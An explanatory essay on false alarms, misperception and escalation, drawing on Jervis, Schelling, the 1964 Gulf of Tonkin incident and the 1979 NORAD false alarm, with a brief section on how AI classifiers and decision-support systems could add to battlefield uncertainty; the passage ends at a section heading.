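# False Alarms and Misperception in Military Decisions, and How AI Could Add to Battlefield Uncertainty

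## How a mistaken report of an attack can lead to war

A false alarm is a report of an attack or threat that does not exist. In August 1964, for example, the United States bombed North Vietnam after two American destroyers reported an attack in the Gulf of Tonkin that never took place. The opposite error is a missed attack, a real attack that nobody detects or believes in time. Either error can produce a misperception, a wrong belief about what an adversary has done, can do or intends.

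The political scientist Jack Levy argues in *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983) that wrong beliefs about capabilities and intentions bear most directly on war. A government that overestimates an enemy's hostility may strike first because it expects an attack, while one that underestimates it may fail to prepare. Levy also emphasizes that, in every historical case, it is hard to establish that leaders misperceived something and to show that the mistake caused the war.

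### False alarms and missed attacks

Suppose a coastal radar station tracks 1,000 small contacts in a year. Ten are attacking boats, and the rest are fishing boats, birds and patches of rough sea. The operator scores each contact from 0 to 100 for its resemblance to an attack. With the alarm set at 60, the station catches nine of the ten attacks and raises 90 false alarms. The commander complains about the false alarms, and the operator raises the setting to 80. With the same radar and the same contacts, false alarms fall to 15, but the station catches only six of the ten attacks.

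The economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960, that a warning system may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. More money and ingenuity can reduce both errors, but on a given budget, tightening the criteria against one error generally loosens them against the other. Anyone who offers a system with fewer false alarms should therefore also state how many attacks it misses.

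*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a study that revisits the Pearl Harbor case, describes an analyst who has seen some signs of a coming attack and must either alert a leader now or wait to learn more. As signals arrive, she revises the probabilities of the possible scenarios, taking into account whether the signals are independent or correlated. Two reports based on the same faulty radar are worth little more than one. Independent confirmation comes from a second source that would not fail for the same reason as the first.

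### Why people see what they expect

In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1968) proposed that decision-makers fit incoming information to the theories they already hold, so that "actors tend to perceive what they expect". The effect is stronger when the data are more ambiguous, as with a faint radar contact at night, and when the analyst or commander is more confident in the theory.

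Part of Jervis's evidence came from psychology. Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards, some with the suit colours reversed, such as red spades. Viewers took longer to recognise the reversed cards than the normal ones, and sometimes mistook them for normal cards at first. Once viewers had found a little support for a first guess, they tended to keep it. But viewers who had correctly identified one reversed card recognised others much faster. In another experiment, advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. Jervis noted that this result shows only that training had made the advanced students readier to see violence, not that they were wrong.

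Jervis did not think it simply irrational to fit new evidence to existing beliefs, because nobody can interpret a fact without some theory, and a person who dropped a well-supported belief at every odd observation would learn very little. Winston Churchill judged Hitler correctly and Neville Chamberlain did not, but in Jervis's view both men fitted ambiguous evidence to beliefs they already held. Advice to keep an open mind is therefore of limited use. Jervis suggested more practical safeguards, such as deciding in advance what evidence would count against the prevailing view and assigning someone to argue for an unpopular one, though these take staff time and cause dissension. People can also explain away contrary reports more easily when they arrive one by one than when they arrive together.

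Jervis also hypothesised that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile, centralised and coordinated than they are. In the dispute over Samoa in the late 1880s, local American and German agents behaved provocatively, and each government tended to mistake the conduct of the other's agents for official policy. In the same way, a stray shot by a nervous crew can look like an attack ordered by its government. Jervis added that suspicion may still be a defensible error for a government that fears a surprise attack more than needless tension.

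These are hypotheses drawn from laboratory experiments and selected historical cases, and Jervis warned that findings about individuals apply to organisations only with great care. According to the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a set of study notes, his 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, developed the argument that perceptions differ from reality in patterns that observers can detect and explain.

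The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the American naval base in Hawaii, in December 1941 is the standard example of a missed attack. In *Pearl Harbor*, Roberta Wohlstetter (1962) examined why the United States was so unprepared even though it could read secret Japanese codes. She distinguished signals, the evidence pointing to the coming event, from noise, the incomplete or conflicting data around it. Some intelligence pointed to Pearl Harbor, but other intelligence pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, as History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* recounts, and American planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. Earlier false alarms had also made the country less alert. A false alarm can thus do harm even when nobody acts on it, because it can make people less likely to believe the next warning.

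### From a mistaken report to a wider war

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force by the American research organisation RAND, counts an increase as escalation only if it crosses a threshold that at least one side considers significant. The two sides may place that threshold differently, and a side may cross it deliberately, without knowing it is there, or by accident.

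In deliberate escalation, a government knows that its act crosses a line and goes ahead anyway. Germany did this in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to strangle the British war economy.

Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately without knowing that the other side will see the act as crossing a line. In late 1950, United Nations forces expelled the North Korean army from South Korea and drove on into the North. Beijing tried to communicate that it intended to intervene, but did so too subtly, and Washington did not recognise how likely intervention was. China entered the war, and two more years of fighting followed. Later work in Chinese records suggests that Beijing had drawn its line at the 38th parallel, much further south than historians had long supposed. They had thought that the UN approach to the Yalu River, on the Chinese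 border, provoked the intervention.

Accidental escalation begins with an event nobody intended, such as a malfunction, a mistaken identification or an unauthorised act. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz, its bombing campaign against British cities.

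RAND notes that escalation in response to a false report of attack resembles accidental escalation in some ways. The response is deliberate, but the event that prompted it is an error. Threats of retaliation can deter deliberate escalation, and plain statements about thresholds can reduce inadvertent escalation. Training, reliable equipment and clear rules of engagement (the orders on when forces may fire) make accidents less likely. But a threat cannot deter an attack that nobody is making, so protection against a false report has to come largely from checking it. RAND also warns that measures to deter an enemy may raise the chance of an accident that provokes escalation.

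In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players who understand their predicament could still become victims of it. Each side fears an attack and knows that the other is also afraid and may strike first to avoid being second. That knowledge adds to each side's fear, so a small initial probability of attack can grow through what Schelling called a "multiplier" effect.

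In a hypothetical example, a government counts peace as 0, a war in which it strikes first as a loss of 50, and a war in which the other side strikes first as a loss of 100. If it estimates the probability that the other side will attack as *p*, waiting has an expected loss of 100*p* and striking has a certain loss of 50, so striking looks better once *p* exceeds 0.5. In calm times *p* might be 0.05, but a report of incoming missiles could raise it to 0.6. The other government can make the same calculation. It knows that its rival's warning system sometimes errs and that an error could lead the rival to attack, so its own estimate of the probability of attack rises before anyone has fired.

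The result depends heavily on the advantage of striking first. If both sides have weapons that would survive an attack, for instance on submarines, the attacker must expect retaliation. Striking first might then mean a loss of 90, and *p* would have to exceed 0.9. Military operations can also make those weapons less likely to survive. RAND cites the political scientist Barry Posen, who argued in the 1980s that NATO attacks on Soviet air-defence radars and missile submarines, even in a conventional war, could make Moscow fear for its nuclear forces and so encourage it to use them. These arguments concern incentives and do not measure how often leaders actually think this way.

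### The steps a report passes through

Between the first signal and the decision to fire there are usually several steps, and an error can enter at each.

| Step | What happens | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A sensor or lookout registers something unusual | Weather, birds or a faulty instrument produce the signal |
| Identification | An operator decides what the object is and whose it is | The operator takes a civilian or friendly craft for an attacker |
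| Written report | An analyst puts the observations into words for people who did not see them | The text leaves out doubts or joins unrelated facts |
| Test for deception | Analysts ask whether someone has planted or forged the evidence | A forgery passes, or analysts reject genuine evidence |
| Choice of response | A commander or political leader decides whether to wait, check, move forces or fire | Haste rules out the options that need time |
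| Action | Crews or machines carry out the decision | They go further than the leader intended |
| Correction | Someone finds the mistake and tries to stop or reverse the action | The correction comes too late, or nobody believes it |

The order of events can vary, since a crew under apparent attack may fire before anyone writes a report, and a correction can come at any point. People who read a report without seeing the original evidence also supply the context it lacks, and they may get it wrong. On 27 November 1941, officials in Washington told General Short, the army commander in Hawaii, to expect "hostile action". As Jervis recounts from Wohlstetter's book, they meant an attack from outside, but Short understood sabotage. They also wrongly believed that he had received the decoded Japanese messages that would have made the warning clear.

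### Where AI enters

Four kinds of AI can take part in these steps:

- A classifier is a program, usually trained on examples, that assigns an object or signal to a category, such as "boat" or "wave".
- A language model is an AI system trained to produce text, such as the model behind a chatbot, and it can draft or summarise an intelligence report.
- A decision-support system is software that analyses information or recommends targets or actions while a person formally decides.
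- An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action.

Militaries already have several of these. Csernatoni (2026), in *The Fog of AI War*, describes the American LUCAS attack drone, which uses vision-based object recognition and first saw combat in February 2026. She also cites reports that language models processed satellite imagery and assessed signals intelligence (information from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions) in that year's Iran conflict. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, presents a case study of COA-GPT, an experimental planning aid that generates possible courses of action for a commander.

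Engineers would have to train a missile-warning algorithm on simulated nuclear attacks because no large collection of real ones exists, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* identifies this as a source of accidents. Faster conventional warfare could also persuade leaders that they must be ready to launch on warning, before an attack has landed. Csernatoni sees a new kind of battlefield uncertainty, in which scores and recommendations arrive faster than anyone can evaluate them. Gallitelli worries about systems whose reasoning the staff cannot inspect, and about officers who rely on them too much.

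AI could also help prevent mistakes. People make the errors that Jervis described, and they make more of them when they are tired or frightened. A program can apply the same criteria to every contact all night and compare each one with thousands of earlier records, although it will repeat any errors in its training data. Csernatoni, a critic of current practice, accepts that AI processes sensor data faster than any human and that such capabilities save lives. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that armed forces test their equipment and want it to work, and that leaders have strong reasons to keep control of escalation. Some of the gloomier predictions assume that they will act against those interests. The article predicts that dangerous uses will be more likely where a state doubts that its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike, which is also where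 the fear that Schelling described is strongest.

There is too little evidence to settle the matter, at least for nuclear forces, where the article describes the use of AI as too recent to assess empirically. The balance is expected to shift over time, because users tend to trust a new technology more than its performance warrants and may later trust it less than it deserves. An officer who trusts a warning system too much may accept a false alarm as real, and one who trusts it too little could dismiss a genuine attack.

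## The Gulf of Tonkin in August 1964, step by step

The false report of 4 August 1964 came two days after a real attack in the same waters, which American operations had helped to provoke. Early that year the US Defense Department took charge of OPLAN 34A, a covert programme that raided the North Vietnamese coast with commandos and fast boats to persuade Hanoi to stop supporting the insurgency in South Vietnam. The boats' crews were South Vietnamese, along with some foreign mercenaries. Americans planned and supplied the raids but could not take part. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, thought the programme was too limited to have much effect.

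The US Navy ran a separate programme, the Desoto patrols, in which a destroyer sailed along the coast with a van full of radio receivers lashed to its deck. Its crew gathered intelligence and asserted the right to sail in international waters. *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* (2001), a once-secret study by Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, is the most detailed account of what followed. According to Hanyok, listening stations in the region knew that the patrols were also meant to stimulate North Vietnamese reactions and record them. The raids and the patrols had separate managers, who did little to coordinate them beyond warning the destroyers to keep clear of the raiders.

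On the night of 30–31 July, raiders shelled the islands of Hon Me and Hon Ngu. The destroyer *Maddox* spent the next two days patrolling near Hon Me while North Vietnamese naval stations tracked it as an "enemy". On the morning of 2 August, the NSA warned American commands in the region that the raids might make Hanoi react more severely to the patrol, but it did not send the warning to the *Maddox*.

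That afternoon three torpedo boats chased the destroyer. The *Maddox* fired first, with three warning shots, although the administration later insisted that the North Vietnamese had. The boats' torpedoes missed, and aircraft from the carrier *Ticonderoga* joined the fight. A single bullet hit the *Maddox*. One of the boats returned home damaged, with four dead and six wounded.

Nobody seriously disputes this attack. According to another NSA history, it happened in broad daylight, and American stations intercepted North Vietnamese messages before and after it. In some of them, one headquarters directed the boats towards the destroyer while another told them not to fight by day. McNamara thought a local commander might have acted on impulse. President Lyndon Johnson protested to Hanoi and did not order a strike, but he added a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, and announced that American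 forces would destroy any future attacker. On the night of 3–4 August the raiders shelled a radar station at Vinh Son, and Hanoi accused the two destroyers of taking part.

### The night of 4 August

At 18:15 local time on 4 August, Marines at a listening post in Phu Bai, South Vietnam, sent the *Maddox* a highest-priority warning of a possible North Vietnamese naval operation against the patrol that night. Twenty-five minutes later, they added that three boats had orders to "make ready for military operations".

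The intercepted text named no target, and the Marines had only the first part of a longer message. The phrase *hanh quan*, which they read as "military operations", can also mean a long march or, at sea, a voyage. Navy analysts at San Miguel in the Philippines translated the same intercept and took it to be about refuelling a damaged torpedo boat. They gave their version a lower priority, and it went out about two hours after the shooting had stopped.

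Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol from the *Maddox*, did not know that the warning's mention of an attack was the Marines' interpretation. He told his superiors that torpedo boats were about to attack. His crews therefore began the night expecting boats, and Jervis later argued that people most readily see what they expect to see.

The weather made mistakes likely. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute describes thunderstorms, rain squalls and waves of up to six feet. The *Maddox*'s long-range air-search radar and the *Turner Joy*'s fire-control radar were out of order. Soon after 20:00, the *Maddox* picked up surface contacts more than 40 miles away, which never came closer than 27 miles. At 21:08, another contact appeared 15 miles to the south-west. Pilots flew to the spot and clearly saw the destroyers' wakes, but no boat.

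At 21:34 a contact appeared on the *Maddox*'s radar only 9,800 yards to the east, closing at nearly 40 knots. Three minutes later, at 6,200 yards, it seemed to turn away, and officers concluded that it had launched a torpedo, although North Vietnamese tactics called for launches from less than 1,000 yards. The *Maddox*'s sonar operator had detected a spike of noise but had not reported it as a torpedo, and the *Turner Joy*'s sonar detected no torpedoes that night. At about 21:40 the destroyers opened fire.

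Most of the shooting came after 22:00. Contacts stayed on the radar screens for a few sweeps and disappeared, then others appeared in new directions. Both ships turned sharply to avoid the reported torpedoes, and every turn led to more torpedo reports, until the officers realised that the sonar was picking up the ships' own propeller noise reflected off the rudders. The crews had reported more than 20 torpedoes. By the Naval Institute's count, they fired 249 five-inch and 123 three-inch shells and dropped four or five depth charges. The officer directing the *Maddox*'s main guns thought he had been shooting at high swells.

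The navy pilot James Stockdale flew low over the destroyers for more than 90 minutes looking for boats to attack. He later recalled "nothing there but black water and American firepower". Although a pilot could miss a small, unlit boat in a squall, torpedo boats at 40 knots would have left wakes, and the *Ticonderoga* reported that its pilots could see the destroyers' wakes from 2,000 to 3,000 yards.

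### What Washington knew, and when

Herrick questioned his crew and, about an hour after the action, sent a message saying that many of the contacts and torpedoes "appear doubtful". He suggested freak weather effects on the radar and overeager sonarmen as possible causes, noted that nobody on the *Maddox* had seen a boat, and recommended a complete evaluation before any further action. Just over an hour later he reported that he was certain the "original ambush was bonafide". Witnesses had told him of cockpit lights or something similar passing near the ship. He still could not estimate how many boats had taken part and thought his own ship's noise might explain some of the reported torpedoes. Officials could therefore quote Herrick as evidence for or against an attack, depending on which message they used.

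Washington was eleven hours behind the Gulf. Hanyok labels Washington times as standard time, but some fit only daylight time, which was then in force. The 09:25 call below may therefore have come an hour later.

| Washington time, 4 August | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:40 | Phu Bai's fuller warning arrives |
| 09:25 | McNamara tells Johnson that an attack is imminent |
| 10:40 | Herrick reports that he has opened fire. Phu Bai reports that two damaged torpedo boats, one of them named in the warning, are waiting for a tow |
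| 12:35 | The action ends |
| 13:27 | Herrick's message of doubt arrives |
| 14:48 | Herrick reports that the original ambush was genuine |
| By 15:00 | Johnson has approved a retaliatory strike |
| 15:33 | The NSA issues a translation that looks like a North Vietnamese report on the battle |
| 16:08 | McNamara asks Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the American commander in the Pacific, whether there might have been no attack. Sharp sees a "slight possibility" and advises holding the strike until they have a definite indication |
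| Just before 17:00 | McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, meet to weigh the evidence |
| 17:23 | Sharp calls again and says that the translation "pins it down better than anything so far". McNamara then releases the strike |
| 17:58 | Herrick reports that the *Maddox* "never positively identified a boat as such" |
| 20:00 | Sharp's headquarters receives the order to carry out the strike |
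| 23:30 | The first aircraft take off |
| 23:36 | Johnson announces the retaliation on television |

McNamara and the Joint Chiefs relied on five points. Sailors on the *Turner Joy* had reported a searchlight and automatic-weapons fire, and one of the destroyers had reported cockpit lights. A North Vietnamese boat had claimed to have fired at two aircraft, and the North Vietnamese had announced the loss of two boats. Finally, Sharp himself had judged that an attack had taken place. The last three points could not independently confirm one another, because the claims about the aircraft and the lost boats came from the same NSA translation, which had also persuaded Sharp.

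American aircraft hit naval bases and an oil depot on 5 August. The North Vietnamese shot down two of them, killing one pilot and capturing another. On 7 August Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, with two votes against it in the Senate. It authorised Johnson to take "all necessary measures" to repel attacks on American forces and prevent further aggression, and he used it as legal cover for the wider war.

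### How two messages became proof of a battle

The decisive translation was wrong in several ways. It quoted a North Vietnamese naval authority as claiming to have shot down two aircraft and adding that "we had sacrificed two ships and all the rest are okay". A North Vietnamese operator had logged the original message for sending at 22:42 local time, about an hour after the destroyers opened fire and almost an hour before they stopped. Writing the message and encoding it by hand had taken time before that. The message could therefore hardly have been a report on a finished battle, but the NSA translation left out both the logging time and the time of interception.

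Hanyok traced the text to two messages that San Miguel had reported separately. In San Miguel's version of the first, the North Vietnamese had shot *at* two aircraft, damaged at least one, and lost "two comrades". This matched their claims and casualties from 2 August. In the second, people had seen aircraft fall into the sea, and an enemy vessel was perhaps damaged. That message concerned the night of 4 August, but Hanyok thinks the observers had seen American flares, star shells and gun flashes. The NSA joined the two messages even though the second had its own North Vietnamese serial number, which shows that it was not a continuation of the first. The NSA also changed the lost comrades to lost ships.

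How this happened remains unclear because the original Vietnamese text is missing from the NSA archive. The team handling the crisis probably had fewer than ten people, working shifts of twelve to sixteen hours, and some of its linguists had left language school only a year or two before. One of them said the analysts were unsure which battle the intercept described. They linked it to the night of 4 August because the times matched, a decision Hanyok compares to a coin toss.

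Other intercepts suggested that there was no attack on 4 August. On 2 August American stations had picked up tracking reports, orders and messages passed between the boats. On 4 August they picked up no attack orders, and they no longer detected the boats' search radars, which they had picked up earlier that day. While the destroyers were firing, the North Vietnamese relayed a position for them that was wrong by about 80 nautical miles. Phu Bai had already reported that the two damaged boats needed towing.

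At 21:30 Washington time, the NSA issued its first summary of the day's events, in which its analysts conceded that the boats in the original warning had probably not taken part. They suggested that other boats had come from Quang Khe, a southern base. The patrol boats there carried no torpedoes and had a top speed of 44 knots, but they would have had to average more than 70 knots to reach the first radar contact by a route that avoided detection, covering about 180 nautical miles in under two and a half hours.

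Later reports were more selective. On 6 August the NSA claimed that the intercepts showed "irrefutably" that the North Vietnamese had fought a planned battle. Part of its evidence was the phrase "Khoai had met the enemy", where Khoai was probably the torpedo-boat commander. In the original message, headquarters told a crew what to do *when* they met the enemy. An official NSA chronology, finished in October, used only six of the 59 intelligence reports that Hanyok identified as relevant to 4 August. All six could be read as showing hostile intent. The chronology later became the main source for the NSA's answers to Senate inquiries.

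Hanyok wrote that nobody had manufactured signals intelligence, but that NSA staff who believed the attack had happened had "deliberately skewed" the later summaries to support it. The Naval Institute's article goes further and claims that he found some intercepts to be "falsified".

### The dispute inside the NSA

Hanyok's study appeared in a classified journal in 2001 but did not become public until 2005. The National Security Archive's *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed" According to Official History and Intercepts* (2005) states that senior NSA officials had tried to block its release, reportedly because they feared comparisons with the flawed intelligence used to justify the Iraq war.

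Louis Giles, the agency's director of policy and records, wrote a rebuttal, *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). He accepted that no attack took place on 4 August but denied that the NSA had skewed or withheld intelligence. He argued that the Marines at Phu Bai had made a prudent assumption after the events of 2 August, and that most commanders would rather have a mistaken warning than none. He wrote that the October chronology was an internal history with very few readers, while the reports that expressed doubts had gone to the CIA, the Joint Chiefs and other recipients. Officials had also told Johnson about the uncertainty over "comrades" and "boats". In Giles's view, the decision to strike rested mainly on eyewitness accounts from the destroyers. He cited McNamara's 1968 Senate testimony that the intercepts were "not the deciding factor".

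Hanyok's *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006) shows from the transcript that Senator Stuart Symington spoke those words and McNamara agreed. McNamara had just called the intercepts one of the major factors, but he had also said he would have reached the same conclusion without them. The afternoon's events fit that claim poorly, because he already had the eyewitness reports when he agreed with Sharp to wait, and he released the strike after Sharp had accepted the translation. An internal NSA history also contradicts Giles, since its author thought Johnson's approach to Congress rested "principally" on signals intelligence.

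Hanyok replied that Johnson's experts had told him the disputed word, "comrades," could mean boats, which is not a reasonable reading in Vietnamese. Giles had also suggested that the NSA discarded the missing text as routine raw material. Hanyok answered that the missing items were numbered reports and their attachments, which the agency had otherwise kept. He cited a memorandum showing that the chronology began as a joint review with the Defense Intelligence Agency.

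Hanyok has the stronger argument about the translation's influence and the selective chronology. His evidence of intent is weaker, because he found no document ordering anyone to slant the reports and inferred intent from a pattern of omissions. Giles is also right that the first summary, which was widely distributed, included an admission that the boats in the warning had probably not taken part, which does not look like complete concealment.

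### Did the false report cause the escalation?

Honest error, skewed reporting and pretext are easy to confuse here. The radar and sonar crews made honest errors, and the Marines at Phu Bai probably did too. The NSA's later summaries and chronology were skewed reporting. A pretext would be a report that leaders used to justify an action they already wanted, whether or not they believed the report.

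The NSA issued its first summary at 21:30, an hour and a half after the order to strike had reached Sharp's headquarters. Skewed summaries therefore cannot explain the strike, although they may have helped the resolution through Congress. The joined translation arrived early enough to affect the decision to strike, but it is harder to establish whether it was an honest mistake without the Vietnamese text.

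There is good evidence that the false report drove events. Johnson had not retaliated for the real attack of 2 August, and two days later McNamara held back a prepared strike until he had what he took for proof. An incident on 18 September provides a rough comparison. Two other destroyers on a Desoto patrol fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts and claimed to have sunk as many as five vessels. The Joint Chiefs prepared another strike but also ordered a search for the next morning, and the searchers found no debris or oil. Johnson did not retaliate, though the absence of proof may not have been the only reason, since he already had his resolution.

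Others believe that leaders already inclined to strike took advantage of a doubtful report. By June 1964 planners had chosen 98 bombing targets in North Vietnam, and William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state, had drafted a resolution giving Johnson wide powers to use force. Johnson shelved it for fear of damaging his moderate image before the November election. His opponent, Barry Goldwater, was accusing him of weakness, and some historians suggest that as soon as the first warning arrived, Johnson decided to use the incident to get his resolution passed. The historian H. R. McMaster, quoted by the Naval Institute, accuses Johnson and McNamara of deceiving Congress and the public.

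The strongest evidence of deception concerns the South Vietnamese raids. McNamara privately told Johnson that the raids undoubtedly had a bearing on the North Vietnamese attack, yet on 6 August he told senators that the navy was "not aware of" any South Vietnamese actions. CIA director John McCone told the National Security Council on 4 August that Hanoi was reacting defensively to attacks on its islands. The administration had not foreseen that Hanoi would link the raids with the destroyers, so the clash of 2 August is better described as inadvertent escalation than as unprovoked aggression.

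McNamara was still asking Sharp at 16:08 whether there had been an attack. He would have had little reason to ask if the truth did not matter to him, though a leader who wants to act may settle for weaker proof. The false report most probably determined when the United States first openly attacked North Vietnam, and it gave Johnson nearly unanimous support in Congress. It explains much less about the war as a whole. The sustained bombing of the North began only in 1965, after an attack on the American base at Pleiku, and Johnson's advisers were already planning for a larger war before August 1964.

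### Where a check could have caught the error

| Step | Error | Check that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the patrol | Officials do not expect Hanoi to link the raids with the destroyers | Ask how both operations look from the North Vietnamese coast |
| Warning | The Marines add a target that the intercept does not name | Send the translated words with the interpretation, and compare San Miguel's version |
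| Radar | Crews treat brief echoes as boats | Require a pilot to see a boat, or both ships to track the same contact |
| Sonar | Crews mistake their own propeller noise for torpedoes | Compare the time of each torpedo report with the ship's own turns |
| Report to Washington | Herrick doubts most of the action but vouches for its beginning | Search for wreckage in daylight, as Herrick suggested |
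| Translation | The NSA joins two messages, changes "comrades" to "ships" and omits the times | Go back to the Vietnamese text, the serial numbers and the logging time |
| Decision | McNamara counts one translation as several pieces of evidence | Trace each point to its original source |
| Later summaries | The NSA leaves out most of the contrary intercepts | Cite every source and list the evidence against the conclusion |
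| Vote in Congress | Members vote without a full account of the raids or the doubts | Obtain Herrick's messages and the record of the raids before voting |

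## Detecting an attack when real attacks are rare

The radar operators on the *Maddox* had to judge doubtful echoes for one night, but a missile-warning centre judges doubtful signals every day, and nearly all of them are harmless. Because real attacks are so rare, most alarms can be false even when the system is very accurate.

### From a measurement to an alarm

After the American missile-warning system failed in June 1980, two US senators investigated it and described how it worked in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). Satellites measured the infrared radiation from burning rocket motors, and the system compared it with signatures from earlier Soviet launches. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar radiation, so somebody has to set an alarm threshold, as the coastal radar operator did in the earlier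 example.

The detection rate is the share of real attacks that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that do. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both. The American system had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch without overwhelming its operators with false alarms, a balance Hart and Goldwater called "a continuing problem".

Officers at four linked command posts then sorted the results: NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado; the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers; the Pentagon's command centre; and the Pentagon's alternate centre in Maryland. They conferred in up to three stages. In the first, a missile display conference, they examined the sensor data. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, they held a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior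 officers and began steps to protect the forces. The third stage, a missile attack conference, would have brought in the president.

Between January 1979 and June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Four events went as far as a threat assessment conference, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

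The system also had ground radars, which track the missile itself, whereas the satellites detect the heat of its motor. Sunlight that causes a false alarm on a satellite should therefore not cause one on a radar. Checking a satellite warning against radar takes time, because the satellites should detect a launch almost at once, but the radars facing the Soviet Union would detect land-based missiles only several minutes into a flight of about 30 minutes. Missiles launched from a submarine near the coast would leave even less time for this check.

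### How likely an alarm is to be real

It is easy to hear "the system detects 99% of attacks" as "an alarm is 99% likely to be real". The second figure also depends on the base rate, which is how often attacks really occur among all the events the system observes. Bayes' rule connects the two. In words, the probability that an alarm is real is the number of real alarms divided by the number of all alarms, real and false. As a formula, with *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate:

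probability that an alarm is real = (*d* × *b*) ÷ (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

A hypothetical warning system judges 1,000 events a day, and a real attack occurs once every ten years on average. The system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm for one in every 100,000 harmless events. Over ten years, it would produce an average of 36.5 false alarms and 0.99 real ones, so only about 2.6% of its alarms would be real.

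The alarm is still strong evidence, because it is 99,000 times more likely during an attack than during a harmless event. But harmless events outnumber attacks by 3.65 million to one, so most alarms are false. Better detection would hardly help, because even if the system caught every attack, only 2.7% of its alarms would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to one in ten million would raise that figure to 73%.

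A second sensor can do more than that if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. Suppose it also detects 99% of attacks and confirms one false alarm in 1,000. The table compares it with a sensor that shares the first one's weakness and confirms half the false alarms.

| Situation | Real alarms a year | False alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sensor alone | 0.099 | 3.65 | 2.6% |
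| An independent second sensor confirms | 0.098 | 0.00365 | 96% |
| A second sensor with the same weakness confirms | 0.098 | 1.825 | 5% |
| First sensor alone, read by an operator who believes attacks are 100 times likelier | 9.9 | 3.65 | 73% |

The two versions of the second sensor have the same detection rate, so a buyer who looked only at that rate could not tell them apart. Commanders who act only when both sensors raise an alarm miss more attacks, about 2% instead of 1%.

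The operators in the first and last rows have the same equipment and the same alarm, and differ only in the base rate they assume. Nobody can look up the base rate for a nuclear missile attack, because no country has yet suffered one. Officers have to estimate it from their view of the political situation, so a misperception about the adversary's intentions can change how they interpret a sensor's alarm. They are right to think an attack is more likely in a real crisis than in a quiet year, but they may overestimate how much more likely. At 73%, the government in the earlier example of mutual fear would already have judged striking first to be better than waiting.

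If the independent second sensor works normally and registers nothing, that is also evidence, and it lowers the frightened operator's 73% to about 2.6%. Officers used this kind of check in both of the American alarms described below.

### November 1979: test data on the live display

On 9 November 1979, the displays at NORAD and other command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, and Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, blame a training tape mistakenly loaded into the computer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which publishes declassified records of the incident, calls the "wrong tape" story a distortion. NORAD was running software that simulated an attack to test its warning computers, and the simulated data somehow passed into the regular display. NORAD's commander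 later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) gave President Jimmy Carter the official explanation, nearly all of it from Harold Brown, the secretary of defense. NORAD's staff could not immediately recognise the data as false, and they began the procedures for a mass attack. But SAC and the Pentagon also received some sensor data that did not pass through NORAD's computer. Within a minute, officers there had noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had picked up no missiles, though both were working normally.

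Officers judged the alarm false less than six minutes after it began, according to Brown. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes between the first appearance of the test data and NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. The figures may differ because the two accounts use different start and end points.

By then at least ten fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Forden adds that missile crews received a preliminary warning, and Wright says that bomber crews went to their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that the nuclear forces had not been ordered to raise their alert. His account is the closest to the event, but he had an interest in reassuring the president.

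Robert Gates, later the director of the CIA, tells a well-known story in his memoirs about an aide waking Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three that morning. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when the aide rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Forden puts the alarm shortly before 9 a.m., so the story has the wrong hour, the wrong date, or both. The June 1980 alarm, which began at 2:26 a.m., would fit the hour better.

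Wright argues that officers were sceptical from the beginning because tensions with Moscow were low. NORAD's briefers later told Senator Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the outset. Within months, the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan. Had the same display appeared then, officers would have started with a much higher estimate of the base rate. The satellites and radars would still have shown no attack, but the officers might have needed more convincing that the warning was false.

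Before the incident, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for tests, but its superiors had refused for lack of money. Afterwards the Air Force set up a separate test facility, for $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditor.

### June 1980: a chip that wrote the number 2

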